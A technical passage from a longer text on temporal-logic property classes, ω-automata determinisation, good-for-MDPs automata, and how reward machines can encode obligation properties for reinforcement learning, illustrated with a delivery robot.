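Reactivity properties combine the two conditions, and researchers use three equivalent ways of doing so.

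- A Streett condition is a list of pairs (Rᵢ, Pᵢ) of sets of states. For every pair, the run must either visit Rᵢ infinitely often or stay inside Pᵢ from some point on.
- A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ). For at least one pair, the run must visit Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often.
- A parity condition gives each state a number. The highest number that the run sees infinitely often must be even. (Some papers use the lowest number, or odd instead of even.)

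The Streett condition matches the normal form for reactivity, a conjunction of formulas GF p ∨ FG q, with one pair for each conjunct. For GF d ∧ FG ¬h, a deterministic automaton needs to store only the last letter. It moves to state H if the letter contains h, to D if it contains d but not h, and to O otherwise. With a parity condition, H gets the number 3, D gets 2 and O gets 1. If hazards recur, the highest recurring number is 3 and the automaton rejects. If hazards stop and depot visits recur, the highest is 2 and it accepts. If both stop, the highest is 1 and it rejects. The same automaton needs one Rabin pair, with B = {H} and G = {D}, but two Streett pairs.

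Manna and Pnueli also classify a property by the cycles of a deterministic automaton that recognises it. A cycle is the set of states that some closed path visits, and it is good if a run r with Inf(r) equal to that set is accepting. The property is a recurrence property exactly when every cycle that contains a good cycle is good. It is a persistence property exactly when every cycle inside a good cycle is good. In the three-state example for GF d ∧ FG ¬h, the cycle {O, D} is good. The property is not a recurrence property because the larger cycle {O, D, H} is not good, and it is not a persistence property because the smaller cycle {O} is not good.

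### Why no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG d

FG d is not a recurrence property, as the previous section showed, so no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. A similar argument on automata shows where determinism matters. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the words satisfying FG d. On {d}{d}{d}…, its run visits an accepting state after some n₁ letters. If we insert one ∅ there and continue with {d} forever, the new word still satisfies FG d, so the run visits an accepting state again some n₂ letters later. We insert another ∅ there and repeat this forever.

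The result is a word of the form

{d}ⁿ¹ ∅ {d}ⁿ² ∅ {d}ⁿ³ ∅ …

This word violates FG d, but its run visits an accepting state before every ∅, so the automaton accepts it, which contradicts the assumption.

Each insertion in the proof relies on determinism. The runs on two words that share a prefix agree on that prefix, so the accepting visits collected so far remain when the rest of the word changes. Extra memory would not help, because the argument doesn't use the finiteness of Q. The obstacle is the Büchi condition, under which an accepting cycle stays accepting when more states are added to it. But for FG d, a good cycle becomes bad as soon as it includes a step away from the depot.

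A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for FG d needs only two states, *wait* and *committed*. In *wait*, it can stay on any letter or move to *committed* on a letter that contains d. In *committed*, it stays on every letter that contains d and has no transition on any other. Only *committed* is accepting. Moving there amounts to a guess that d holds from now on.

For example, in the word ∅ {d} ∅ {d}{d}{d}…, d becomes permanent at step 3, counting from 0. A run that commits at step 1 gets stuck at step 2. A run that waits until step 3 and then commits is accepting, and one accepting run is enough for the automaton to accept the word. If the robot leaves the depot infinitely often, every run either gets stuck or stays in *wait* forever, so the automaton rejects the word. The insertion argument fails here because each extra ∅ makes the previously accepting run get stuck, but another run that waited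 longer is accepting instead.

### Does a higher class need a nondeterministic automaton?

Every recurrence property has a deterministic Büchi automaton, even though recurrence is above obligation in the hierarchy. Properties outside the recurrence class, such as FG d, need nondeterministic Büchi automata. The common shorthand that properties low in the hierarchy have deterministic automata, while higher ones need nondeterministic automata, is therefore wrong for recurrence properties. The pattern is different for other acceptance conditions. Černá and Pelánek worked out which properties each kind of automaton recognises, covering both conditions on Inf(r) and "occurrence" conditions, which depend on the states that a run visits at least once.

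| Acceptance condition | Deterministic automata recognise | Nondeterministic automata recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence Büchi (visit a marked state at least once) | Guarantee | Persistence |
| Occurrence co-Büchi (never visit a marked state) | Safety | Safety |
| Occurrence Streett | Obligation | Persistence |
| Büchi | Recurrence | Reactivity |
| Co-Büchi | Persistence | Persistence |
| Streett | Reactivity | Reactivity |

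All six classes appear in the deterministic column. Guessing adds power in only three rows. It adds none in the co-Büchi row, so even a nondeterministic co-Büchi automaton cannot recognise GF d.

Co-Büchi automata do not need to guess, because a deterministic automaton can follow all their runs at once. It keeps the set of states that some run could have reached without visiting a rejecting state since the last reset. When this set becomes empty, the deterministic automaton enters a rejecting state and resets the set to the non-rejecting states reachable at the next step. If the original automaton has an accepting run, that run eventually stops visiting rejecting states, and the set empties at most once more after that. Conversely, if the resets stop, König's lemma gives an infinite run that avoids rejecting states after the last reset.

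A translation program may return a nondeterministic automaton even when a deterministic one exists, so its output is not a reliable guide to whether an automaton must guess. In an example from Spot's documentation, the translator returns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the recurrence property G(G b ∨ F a), even when the user asks for a deterministic one. The user can get a deterministic Büchi automaton by requesting parity acceptance and then converting the result. For the obligation formula ¬(¬F a U ¬b), the translator by default returns a nondeterministic automaton with three states because the deterministic one is larger.

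Properties outside the recurrence class are fairly rare among the formulas that people write for verification. Spot classifies 55 formula patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Thirty-seven are safety properties, 1 is a guarantee, 2 are obligations and 12 are recurrence properties that belong to no lower class. Deterministic Büchi automata recognise all 52 of these. The other three are a persistence property and two reactivity properties.

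### McNaughton's theorem and the cost of determinism

McNaughton proved in 1966 that deterministic automata with what is now called the Muller condition recognise every ω-regular property. This condition lists every set of states that is allowed as Inf(r). Deterministic Rabin, Streett and parity automata are equally expressive. With any of these conditions, no class in the hierarchy requires guessing, but a deterministic automaton can be much larger than an equivalent nondeterministic one.

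For finite words, the standard way to remove guesses is the subset construction, in which the new automaton's state is the set of states that the old one could be in. This is not enough for Büchi automata, because the set records whether some run is in an accepting state but not whether the same run keeps returning to one. In the two-state automaton for FG d, for example, the set is {*wait*, *committed*} after a letter that contains d and {*wait*} after any other letter. Suppose that a set counts as accepting when it contains an accepting state. If a robot visits the depot every tenth step, the new automaton reaches {*wait*, *committed*} infinitely often, so it accepts a word that violates FG d. Each visit to *committed* belongs to a different run, which soon gets stuck.

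In this small example, a co-Büchi condition with {*wait*} as the rejecting state fixes the problem. In general, the deterministic automaton must record more than the subset construction does. Safra's 1988 construction keeps a tree of subsets, which can be used to determine whether some run visits accepting states infinitely often. It turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with at most 2^O(n log n) states, compared with 2ⁿ for the subset construction.

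Determinism can also require many more states low in the hierarchy. The guarantee formula F(d ∧ Xⁿ h) requires a depot visit followed by a hazard exactly n steps later. A nondeterministic automaton guesses which depot visit matters, counts n steps and checks for h, so it needs only n + 2 states. A deterministic automaton must track which of the last n steps were at the depot, because a hazard n steps after any of those visits would satisfy the formula. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of visits, and each needs its own state. With n = 20, the nondeterministic automaton has 22 states and the deterministic one has at least 1,048,576. A deterministic automaton can still recognise this property, whereas no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise FG d.

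A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the LTL formula it is built from, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, note that translating LTL into deterministic automata takes doubly exponential time. Checking a known MDP against an LTL formula also takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, so using a different automaton cannot avoid this cost. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton can take doubly exponential space, but one exponential is enough if the formula uses only past operators.

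A property's class affects how far its automaton can be shrunk. Spot can produce a deterministic weak automaton with the fewest possible states for any obligation property. For classes above obligation, finding the smallest deterministic automaton is NP-complete in general, so programs usually use faster reductions that may not find it.

### Guessing in a random environment

A nondeterministic automaton can be smaller than an equivalent deterministic one, but it has to guess. Guessing works for checking an ordinary program, because a search for a faulty execution can choose the execution and the automaton's run together. An agent in an MDP, however, has to settle each guess before it knows how later random events will turn out. In *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2022) explain that nondeterminism is difficult to use in synthesis and control because each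 guess should suit all possible futures.

When the product uses a nondeterministic automaton, the agent makes the automaton's choices as well as its own. In the product state (s, q), the agent chooses an action a for the environment and a next state q′ from those the automaton allows. It tries to maximise the probability that the automaton's run is accepting.

Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin at every step, so each letter is heads or tails, and the agent has only one action. After reading the first letter, whatever it is, the automaton moves to either *expect heads* or *expect tails*. If the second letter matches the guess, the automaton enters an accepting sink. If not, it gets stuck. The automaton accepts every word because one of the two guesses is always right, so the true satisfaction probability is 1. But the agent must choose between the two states before the second toss,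 so its run in the product is accepting with probability only 1/2.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter version in which the automaton must predict every toss. The true probability of satisfying the property is again 1, but the agent can achieve at most 0 in the product. In both versions, every word satisfies the property and a one-state deterministic automaton recognises it, so the problem comes from the choice of automaton, not from the property's place in the hierarchy.

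Such an automaton can also make the agent choose the wrong policy. Suppose the property is instead "the second letter is not a hazard", and the automaton guesses between heads and tails as before. After the first letter, the agent can choose between two routes. The first produces heads or tails with probability 0.5 each, so it always satisfies the property. The second produces heads with probability 0.6 and a hazard with probability 0.4, so it satisfies the property with probability 0.6. In the product, however, the first route succeeds with probability only 0.5, while the second succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent guesses heads. An agent that optimises the product therefore picks the hazardous route.

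### Good-for-MDPs automata

The condition that rules out these errors compares two values. For an MDP M and an automaton 𝒜, the semantic value is the highest probability, over all policies, that 𝒜 accepts the robot's word. The syntactic value is the highest probability, over all policies in the product, that the run of 𝒜 is accepting. The syntactic value is never larger, because an accepting run exists only on a word that 𝒜 accepts. If 𝒜 is deterministic, the two values are equal. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the two values are equal in every MDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes explicit that this definition covers only finite MDPs.

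The two-state guessing automaton for FG d meets this condition, although it has to predict that the robot will stay at the depot for ever. The proof uses end components, which are sets of MDP states and actions in which an agent can stay for ever while reaching every state of the set. Under any policy, the states and actions that the agent uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the run satisfies FG d, d holds in every state of that component. An agent can therefore keep the automaton in *wait* until it reaches a component where d always holds, then commit and stay there. The automaton's run then succeeds as often as the best policy satisfies FG d.

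A run of this automaton loses nothing by waiting, because from *wait* it can still commit at any later depot visit. The agent can also make the prediction come true by its own actions. In the coin example, the agent has to guess at a fixed time and cannot influence the toss.

Guessing correctly is harder against an opponent than against chance. Take the property GF d ∨ GF c, which requires infinitely many visits to the depot or infinitely many to the coffee machine. An automaton can wait for a while and then commit to watching one of the two places. An opponent who controls the robot can wait until the automaton commits to the depot and from then on send the robot only to the coffee machine. In a finite MDP, the places that recur are settled once the robot's run enters its final component, so the agent can wait until then and commit to the right one. Hahn and colleagues use an automaton of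 this kind to show that some good-for-MDPs automata fail against an opponent.

Abu Radi and her coauthors study history-determinism, the stricter requirement that an opponent imposes. An automaton is history-deterministic if a fixed rule, using only the letters read so far, finds an accepting run on every word the automaton accepts. They recount that history-deterministic Büchi automata recognise only what deterministic Büchi automata do, so none recognises FG d. Good-for-MDPs Büchi automata don't have this limit because the agent can adapt its guesses to the MDP and may fail on a set of words with probability 0. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) states that every ω-regular property has a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton.

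### Which limit-deterministic automata are suitable?

Most of the good-for-MDPs automata that people use are limit-deterministic. The states of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton fall into two parts. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and no run leaves it, so the automaton makes no more guesses once it has reached an accepting state. In the automaton for FG d, the first part is *wait* and the second is *committed*.

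Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced limit-deterministic Büchi automata, building on earlier work by Vardi, to decide whether a random system satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) explains that unrestricted nondeterministic Büchi automata give wrong answers to this question, and that deterministic ones cannot express all of LTL. Limit-deterministic automata can express every ω-regular property with much less freedom to guess.

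Being limit-deterministic is not sufficient, however. The coin automaton that guesses once is also limit-deterministic, since its only accepting state is a sink with no guesses left to make, but the harmful guess comes before that state. An automaton avoids this problem if its first part keeps every option available until the agent is ready to commit to one.

Hahn and colleagues describe a standard construction that does this for any nondeterministic Büchi automaton. The first part is the subset construction, which follows all possible runs and makes no guess. At any step, the agent may jump to the second part by choosing a non-empty subset of the currently reachable states. The second part follows the chosen states deterministically. It keeps a set S of the states that the chosen runs have reached and a smaller set S′ of those reached through an accepting transition since the last reset.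 When S′ equals S, the automaton makes an accepting transition and resets S′ to the empty set. If this happens infinitely often, then by König's lemma a single run of the original automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

For the coin automaton, the first part holds both *expect heads* and *expect tails* after the first letter. After the second toss only the accepting sink remains, so the agent selects it and succeeds with probability 1. The agent no longer has to guess the toss, but it must still choose when to jump. For FG d, the agent must select {*committed*} alone. If it also selected *wait*, the second part would never make an accepting transition, because *wait* is never reached through an accepting transition and so never enters S′.

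Reinforcement learning papers often write the jump as a silent transition, which changes the automaton's state without reading a letter. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a definition in which the automaton is deterministic on all real letters, before and after the jump. The agent then has an extra kind of action, jumping, and chooses when to jump and to which state.

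A learning agent can struggle with the number of possible jumps. For an automaton with n states, it may have to choose among up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. Hahn and colleagues therefore also build "slim" automata, in which each state has at most two next states per letter. These automata are usually not limit-deterministic, but they are good for MDPs. Their states are pairs of sets like S and S′, so there are at most 3ⁿ of them.

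Combining automata also needs care. Suppose a random event sends the robot permanently to the east wing or the west wing, and the property is "east for ever from some point on, or west for ever from some point on". The textbook automaton for "or" chooses which condition to check at the start, before the random event, so if the wings are equally likely, the agent succeeds with probability 1/2 instead of 1. De Giacomo and colleagues instead run both automata side by side and accept if either accepts, and they prove that the result is good for MDPs whenever both parts are. With "and", the number of choices can multiply. If a formula joins 42 persistence conditions, there can be 2⁴² combinations of jumps on a single letter. Considering the conditions in turn reduces this to two choices per letter, but requires 42 times as many states.

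Checking whether a given Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard. However, Abu Radi and colleagues prove that a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs if, whenever it has a choice, all the options lead to states from which it accepts the same words. The coin automaton does not meet this condition, since *expect heads* and *expect tails* accept different words. The automaton for FG d does not meet it either but is still good for MDPs, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

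Hahn and colleagues show that building a good-for-MDPs automaton from an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for a deterministic automaton. A faster construction would make it possible to check MDPs against LTL formulas faster than the known lower bound allows. In practice, good-for-MDPs automata are often smaller than deterministic ones. They can also keep the simple Büchi condition, which later sections use to build rewards for properties above obligation.

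The same idea extends to reward machines. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward machine whose transition function can return several next states, and the agent chooses one of them together with its action. If the reward machine is deterministic, any guess has to be added to the environment as an extra action.

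## Why do obligation properties fit a reward machine when higher ones do not?

After every step, the deterministic weak automaton for an obligation property gives a provisional verdict, which is "true" if the current state is accepting and "false" if it is rejecting. On every word, the verdict changes only finitely often, and the last verdict is correct. A reward machine can therefore emit a reward whenever the verdict changes, and these rewards add up to the truth value of the property. For properties above obligation, no rule that computes a verdict from the prefix converges to the correct verdict on every word.

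### Rewarding changes of verdict

The reward machine has the same states and transitions as a deterministic weak automaton for the property. Let c(u) be 1 if the state u is accepting and 0 if it is rejecting. When the machine moves from u to u′, it emits c(u′) − c(u), which is +1 on a move from a rejecting to an accepting state, −1 on the reverse move, and 0 otherwise. All states in a strongly connected component have the same value of c, so the machine can emit a non-zero reward only when the run passes from one component to another.

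If the run visits the states u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the total reward after n steps is

(c(u₁) − c(u₀)) + (c(u₂) − c(u₁)) + … + (c(uₙ) − c(uₙ₋₁)) = c(uₙ) − c(u₀).

The sum over the first n steps telescopes to c(uₙ) − c(u₀), because the terms in between cancel. A run changes component only finitely often, so c(uₙ) eventually settles at 1 if the word has the property and at 0 if not. The total reward is therefore the truth value minus c(u₀). Because c(u₀) is the same for every word, the machine realises the property at the word level.

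As with any word-level realisation, a policy's expected total reward is then its satisfaction probability plus a constant, here −c(u₀). The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities. But the rewards must be undiscounted, because with discounting a later −1 no longer cancels an earlier +1.

For F d ∧ G ¬h, the automaton has the states *before*, *after* and *failed*, and only *after* is accepting. The machine emits +1 when the robot first reaches the depot without having met a hazard, and −1 if the robot then meets one. If the robot meets a hazard before reaching the depot, the machine emits 0.

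| The robot's run | Non-zero rewards | Total | F d ∧ G ¬h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the depot, never meets a hazard | +1 | 1 | True |
| Reaches the depot, meets a hazard later | +1, −1 | 0 | False |
| Meets a hazard before reaching the depot | None | 0 | False |
| Never reaches the depot or a hazard | None | 0 | False |

Emitting −1 for the first hazard whenever it occurs can make the optimal robot one that never satisfies the property. Suppose the only route to the depot leads to a hazard first with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a safe delivery. A robot that takes this route satisfies the property with probability 0.4, and a robot that stays where it is satisfies it with probability 0. With −1 for every first hazard, the expected totals are 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0, so the optimal robot stays where it is. With the telescoping rewards, the totals are 0.4 and 0, so the optimal robot takes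 the route.

The constant matters when the initial state is accepting, as it is for the property "if the robot ever picks up a parcel, it must at some time visit the depot." The verdict starts as "true" because the robot has not picked up a parcel. If the robot has not yet visited the depot, its first pick-up earns −1, and the first depot visit after that earns +1. The total reward is 0 if the property holds and −1 if it does not.

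Some obligation properties need more rewards. If the robot must visit the depot either exactly once or at least three times, the machine emits +1, −1 and +1 on the first three visits. De Giacomo and colleagues define a rank for automaton states that bounds the number of remaining switches between accepting and rejecting. Accepting components have even ranks and rejecting components have odd ranks. A component with no exit has rank 0 if it is accepting and 1 if it is rejecting. Any other component takes the lowest rank of the right parity that is at least as high as the rank of every successor. For F d ∧ G ¬h, the ranks of *failed*, *after* and *before* are 1, 2 and 3. Ranks never rise along a run, so this machine, which starts at rank 3 and can go no lower than 1, emits at most two non-zero rewards.

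If no run can visit a state twice, whether that state is accepting makes no difference to the property, but a careless choice can make the machine emit a +1 and immediately take it back. Each such state inherits the highest rank among its successors, and De Giacomo and colleagues make it accepting exactly when that rank is even, which removes the superfluous rewards.

No single bound covers all obligation properties. Manna and Pnueli classify them by how many conditions of the form G p ∨ F q each one needs, and show that each extra condition allows new properties. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) proves that this classification corresponds to a hierarchy of verdict functions, which assign a verdict to every prefix. The lowest level contains the guarantee properties, whose verdicts can only change from "false" to "true", and the safety properties, whose verdicts can only change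 from "true" to "false".

### Why no total settles for GF d

The two-state automaton for GF d records whether the last letter contained d. For this automaton, the telescoping rule gives a reward of +1 whenever the robot arrives at the depot and −1 whenever it leaves. If the robot spends every tenth step at the depot, the property holds, but the running total never converges because it keeps alternating between 1 for one step and 0 for the next nine.

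No other reward machine can fix this. Suppose some machine's running total, plus a constant, converges to 1 on every word that satisfies GF d and to 0 on every other word. The following procedure builds a word on which the machine fails.

1. Start with any prefix and extend it with the letter {d}. If {d} continued for ever, the word would satisfy GF d and the total would converge to 1. So after finitely many steps the total is above 1/2. Stop there.
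2. Now extend the prefix with ∅. If ∅ continued for ever, the word would violate GF d and the total would converge to 0. So after finitely many steps the total is below 1/2. Stop there.
3. Go back to step 1 and repeat for ever.

The resulting word contains {d} infinitely often, so it satisfies GF d and the total should converge to 1. But the total falls below 1/2 infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

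The argument uses only the fact that the machine's total after n steps is determined by the first n letters. It therefore also rules out machines with infinitely many states and reward functions that read the entire history, whether the rewards are whole numbers or arbitrary real numbers. No total can converge to the truth value of FG d either. If one did, 1 minus that total would converge to the truth value of GF ¬d, which the procedure rules out once its two letters are exchanged.

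One possible way around the argument is to allow infinite totals. A machine that emits 1 for every depot visit has an infinite total exactly on the words that satisfy GF d. But its expected total is then infinite for every policy with a satisfaction probability above 0, so a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has the same expected total as one that always succeeds. Another is to keep the telescoping rewards and score a run by the highest value to which the running total returns infinitely often. This score is correct for GF d, but it is the Büchi condition in another form, and an algorithm that maximises a sum of rewards does not optimise it.

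These results concern word-level realisation. A reward for each depot visit can still produce an optimal policy for GF d in some buildings, as the first section showed.

### Convergent verdicts characterise obligation

The argument for GF d generalises. Among the properties that a finite automaton can recognise, the obligation properties are exactly those for which some verdict function converges to the truth value on every word.

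The telescoping construction proves one direction. For the other, suppose a verdict function converges to 1 on every word with the property and to 0 on every other word, and let Φ be the set of prefixes whose verdict is above 1/2. All but finitely many prefixes of a word are in Φ if the word has the property, and only finitely many are if it does not. The property therefore equals both R(Φ) and P(Φ), so it is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Manna and Pnueli showed that every property in both classes is an obligation property.

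The restriction to finite automata is necessary. In the counting example from the second section, a machine with unlimited memory could track the count, and its verdicts would converge on every word even though the property is not an obligation property.

Suppose a finite reward machine's running total converges on every word. If a transition on a reachable cycle emitted a non-zero reward, the total would keep jumping by that amount on a word that goes round the cycle forever, and so would not converge. So every transition on a reachable cycle emits 0, and the machine can emit non-zero rewards only when it passes from one strongly connected component to another. The running total can therefore take only finitely many values. If we store it in the machine's state and make the states that store the value for "true" accepting, we get a deterministic weak automaton. At the word level, finite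 reward machines thus realise exactly the obligation properties that finite automata can recognise.

The smallest reward machine for an obligation property has either the same number of states as the property's smallest deterministic weak automaton or one fewer. That automaton is unique, and De Giacomo and colleagues note that it can be computed from an automaton with n states in time proportional to n log n. For ¬h U d, it has one state for "not yet decided", an accepting sink and a rejecting sink. A reward machine emits 0 for ever in both sinks, so it can merge them into a single "finished" state. It cannot merge any other pair, because two histories can share a machine state only if the property's truth values after them differ by the same amount on every continuation. That happens only when the truth values agree on all continuations, or when one history makes the property certain and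 the other makes it impossible.

Monitorability is a weaker condition than convergent verdicts. A property is monitorable if every prefix has some finite continuation that settles whether the property holds, whatever comes next. Every obligation property that a finite automaton can recognise is monitorable, because from any state of the weak automaton some sequence of letters leads to a component with no exit. GF d is not monitorable. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* that every prefix has one continuation that satisfies such a property and another that violates it.

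Some monitorable properties lie above obligation in the hierarchy. For example, F c ∨ GF d requires one visit to the coffee machine or infinitely many to the depot. It is monitorable because a coffee visit is always still possible and would satisfy it. On words without c, however, it reduces to GF d, and no verdict function converges to the correct verdict on all of those words. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) recounts that an earlier paper equated the monitorable properties with the obligation properties, and that its authors later corrected the claim.

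### How many specifications are obligations?

*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of obligation properties in six collections of LTL formulas. The formulas in the last column are "syntactic obligations", which can be recognized as obligation properties from their operators alone.

| Collection | Formulas | Obligations | Syntactic obligations |
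|---|---|---|---|
| Dwyer and colleagues' specification patterns | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Somenzi and Bloem | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| Etessami and Holzmann | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| BEEM (model-checking benchmarks) | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Liberouter (a hardware project) | 55 | 30 | 26 |
| Synthesis competition | 959 | at least 262 | 110 |

The paper's appendix lists 27 formulas for Somenzi and Bloem instead of 25, with the same 16 obligations. De Giacomo and colleagues give lower figures for two of the collections, 25 of 55 and 13 of 25. These match the numbers of syntactic obligations, so the two papers' figures seem to be counts of different things.

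The figure for the synthesis competition is a lower bound because the classification program did not classify every formula. It found 262 obligations and 401 formulas in higher classes, but ran longer than 60 seconds or failed for another reason on the other 296. The true share of obligations is therefore between 27% and 58%.

Dwyer's patterns and the synthesis competition also differ in the kind of obligations they contain. Only two of the 40 obligations among Dwyer's patterns need rewards in both directions, because the rest are safety or guarantee properties. In the synthesis competition, at least 172 specifications are obligations that are neither safety nor guarantee properties. A competition specification describes everything a controller must do, often under assumptions about its environment, while each of Dwyer's patterns describes a single requirement.

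People wrote all these formulas to verify programs or construct controllers, so the counts are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning tasks. They suggest that telescoping rewards cover most single requirements but a smaller share of complete specifications. One recurring requirement is often enough to move a conjunction above obligation.

A designer can check whether a given formula is an obligation. Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe the test that Spot uses, which improves on an earlier one by Dax and colleagues:

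1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton N.
2. Apply the subset construction to N, ignoring which states are accepting. This gives a deterministic automaton D.
3. Run N and D side by side. Make a component of D accepting if N can be in an accepting component at the same time.
4. D is now weak and accepts every word that satisfies the formula, but it may accept others too. Check this by combining D with an automaton for the formula's negation.

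If D accepts no word that violates the formula, the formula is an obligation and D is a deterministic weak automaton for it. Otherwise, the formula belongs to a higher class. For GF d, the two states of D form a single component, which step 3 makes accepting. D then accepts every word, including those with no depot visit, so by step 4 GF d is not an obligation.

### Translating obligations into weak automata

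Until 2026, Spot produced the weak automaton for an obligation by building a nondeterministic automaton, making it deterministic with the subset construction, and merging equivalent states. The method of Duret-Lutz and colleagues builds the deterministic automaton directly from any syntactic obligation formula. Every obligation that LTL can express has an equivalent formula of this kind.

Each state of their automaton is a formula that says what the rest of the word must satisfy. The initial state is the original formula, and reading a letter replaces each part with what remains to be done:

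- F φ becomes "true" if the letter completes φ. Otherwise F φ remains, together with any part of φ that is already under way.
- G φ remains, together with whatever the letter leaves to be done for φ. It becomes "false" if the letter violates φ.
- φ U ψ becomes "true" if the letter completes ψ. If the letter satisfies φ but not ψ, φ U ψ remains.

A letter with neither d nor h leaves the formula F d ∧ G ¬h unchanged. A letter with d but not h satisfies F d, so only G ¬h remains. Any letter with h reduces the formula to "false". The formulas F d ∧ G ¬h, G ¬h and "false" are the states *before*, *after* and *failed*.

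The formulas also determine which states are accepting. A pending F or U counts as 0, since it fails if nothing more happens, and a pending G or W counts as 1. Combining these values with the formula's "and", "or" and "not" gives 0 for F d ∧ G ¬h, 1 for G ¬h and 0 for "false". These are the values of c in the telescoping rewards, so the construction gives the reward machine directly.

Without simplification, the formulas might grow forever. For example, if a and b hold at every step, (G a) W (G b) becomes G b ∨ (G a ∧ ((G a) W (G b))) after the first letter, and each further letter makes it longer. Duret-Lutz and colleagues treat G a, G b and (G a) W (G b) as true-or-false variables, and merge formulas that are equivalent as Boolean expressions. The formula after the second letter is then the same as the one after the first. In general, this merging leaves finitely many states.

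The number of letters is another obstacle, because each letter is a set of labels and ten labels allow 1,024 sets. The method therefore stores each state's transitions in a multi-terminal binary decision diagram rather than listing one for every letter. The diagram tests one label at a time, and each endpoint gives the next state. States share identical parts of their diagrams, and standard operations combine the diagrams of two subformulas into the diagram for their conjunction or disjunction.

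Duret-Lutz and colleagues implemented the method in Spot 2.15 and compared it with Spot's older methods and two other translators, ltl3tela and ltl2dela, on 494 syntactic obligations. Of these, 310 came from 17 families of formulas that grow with a parameter n, 76 from the five smaller collections in the table, and 108 from the synthesis competition. Each program had 60 seconds per formula. The new method was faster than all the others on 15 of the 17 families, often by an order of magnitude. These times include writing out the finished automaton in an explicit format, which is slow for the new method. Minimising the automaton added almost no time. The paper plots the results on logarithmic scales and does not give an overall speed-up.

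They also tested synthesis, which means building a controller that satisfies the formula whatever inputs it receives. This can be treated as a game between the controller and an environment that chooses the inputs. On a weak automaton, the game can be solved one component at a time, starting with those that have no exit. De Giacomo and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the game, while the fastest known algorithms for general Büchi games take quadratic time. On the 108 competition specifications, the new translation made Spot's synthesis tool faster, and solving the game directly on the decision diagrams made it faster still. The comparison with SemML, a former competition winner, is less informative because SemML is designed for hard specifications, and start-up accounts for most of its running time on easy ones.

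A later release of Spot also translates LTL with quantifiers over labels, and according to its release notes, syntactic obligations are the easier case. Such quantifiers can express "the robot is at the depot at every even-numbered step", which LTL alone cannot. If d means that the robot is at the depot, the formula is true when there is an extra label e that holds at exactly the even-numbered steps, and d holds whenever e does.

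Spot's older method was faster on the remaining two families, which Kupferman and Rosenberg designed as a worst case. In one, a formula of length proportional to n needs a deterministic Büchi automaton with at least about 2^(2ⁿ) states, so no translator can keep the result small. In the other, with n = 3, the new method built 7,559 states and reduced them to the minimum of 6,207. The older method built a nondeterministic automaton with 1,381 states, then a deterministic one with 6,454, and reached the same minimum. A reward machine for this formula would need at least 6,206 states, and in a building with 100 rooms the product could have more than 600,000.

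## What can reward machines for finite episodes express?

Reinforcement learning usually uses episodes that end after finitely many steps. To build a reward machine for an episodic task, designers often write the task in LTLf, translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, and put rewards on the automaton's transitions. This works for every LTLf formula, including those that begin with GF or FG, but GF and FG formulas no longer express recurrence and persistence on a finite episode.

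### From a formula to rewards

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, describe the translation. The designer writes a list of pairs (r, φ), each of which means that the agent receives the reward r after every step at which the sequence so far satisfies φ. The reward machine is then built in two steps:

1. Translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the finite words satisfying it.
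2. Run the automata side by side. After each letter, emit the sum of the rewards whose automata are now in an accepting state.

If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the reward machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. The same construction works for regular expressions, LTL with past operators, and any other language whose formulas translate into finite automata. It also works for the safe and co-safe fragments of ordinary LTL, which express safety and guarantee properties respectively. For these, the automaton detects the prefix that settles whether the property holds.

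The first step can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf formula, so the reward machine can be doubly exponential in size too. Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2* that the product's state space then grows in the same way. But Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice.

Emitting a reward after every satisfying prefix can reward the same achievement many times. For F d, a robot that first reaches the depot at step 3 of a ten-step episode (steps 0 to 9) earns 7, and one that arrives at step 8 earns 2. In their coffee example, Camacho and colleagues prevent this by extending the formula to require that, once the robot has coffee, it is in the office at the last step and at no earlier one.

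Alechina and Logan describe a "task completion" machine that emits a non-zero reward only when it enters a terminal state, for example 1 for success and −∞ for failure. In a random environment, if every attempt has even a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected reward of trying is −∞, so a robot that maximizes expected reward never tries.

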